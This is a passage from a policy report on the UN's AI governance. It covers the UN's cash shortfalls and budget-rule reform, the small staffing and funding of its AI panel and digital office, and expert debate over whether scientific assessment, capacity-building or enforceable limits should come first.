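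An approved budget doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). In September the United States paid $725 million and China $641 million. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reported that members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that a single country (the United States) owed more than 90% of that.

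An old rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent because some members had not paid. The Assembly changed this rule for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, Xinhua reported. Ramanathan said the reform would keep the UN going until its finances could be repaired, but was not enough to sustain it beyond that. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) makes a similar point about the staff cuts, which reduce spending but don't make governments pay on time.

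The UN's AI work had few staff to begin with. When governments approved the digital office in December 2024, they followed advice not to give it ten new posts, including two for policy researchers, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The office started with posts converted from the technology envoy's team. The Panel depends on donors and on staff from other UN bodies, and the Global Dialogue received no new money from the regular budget either.

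Scientific assessment is the cheapest of the three roles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) spent 6.9 million Swiss francs from its trust fund in 2025 (IPCC, 2026), well under 1% of the $3 billion Guterres wants for his proposed AI fund. The IAEA, whose inspectors would be a model for enforcing limits, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year for all its work.

Even inexpensive scientific assessment can run short of money. The climate panel's trust fund received only 3.8 million francs in 2025, and its cash fell to 14.7 million. At that rate of loss, the cash would run out in less than five years. The AI panel has no comparable reserve on record, so a bad year for donations could affect it much sooner.

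### Which role should come first?

Shared scientific evidence makes it harder for a government to reject a limit on AI by denying the danger. When Guterres presented the Panel, he said it could help give rival countries common ground, according to the United Nations. Fournier-Tombs makes a stronger claim in the Global Observatory, calling technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite for any global commitment" on protecting people from AI. That goes too far, since governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists had explained the hole over Antarctica.

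Many developing countries put capacity first, as they did in their submissions to the Geneva meeting. Participants at the United Nations Foundation event argued that the biggest future divide would be between countries able to shape AI and those that only consume it. They wanted governance and capacity-building to proceed together, but they also wanted a selective agenda. It will be hard to do both with so few staff.

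Experts at a 2024 workshop gave a practical reason for not leaving capacity-building until last. According to the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024), they thought the UN could coordinate minimum standards that governments would enforce at home. But they warned that countries have very unequal means of enforcement, and that governments would have to reduce this gap before the standards could work everywhere.

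The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing in September 2026, and scientists such as Bengio, want to move faster on limits because a disaster could happen before every country has trained inspectors. This argument is strong for rules on frontier developers, since only a few governments need the skills to enforce them, but weaker for checks on DNA suppliers.

Others doubt that the UN can do much, whatever order it takes the three roles in. Pavlina Pavova, a cyber policy expert at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, said the UN's new AI bodies would play "a confidence-building role at best", according to CyberScoop's *UN seeks to build consensus on 'safe, secure and trustworthy' AI*. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis expected leading AI countries to resist advice from experts in countries that use little AI, which he compared to passengers "telling you how to drive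 the bus". Those countries may know less about building AI, but they can still reasonably ask about its safety.

Tiffany Saade, who advises Lebanon's government on AI, told CyberScoop that leading governments and AI companies would need incentives to follow the UN's recommendations. Most proposed deals offer technology to countries that lack it, which gives the United States and China little reason to accept limits. Access to other countries' markets might be a better incentive for them.
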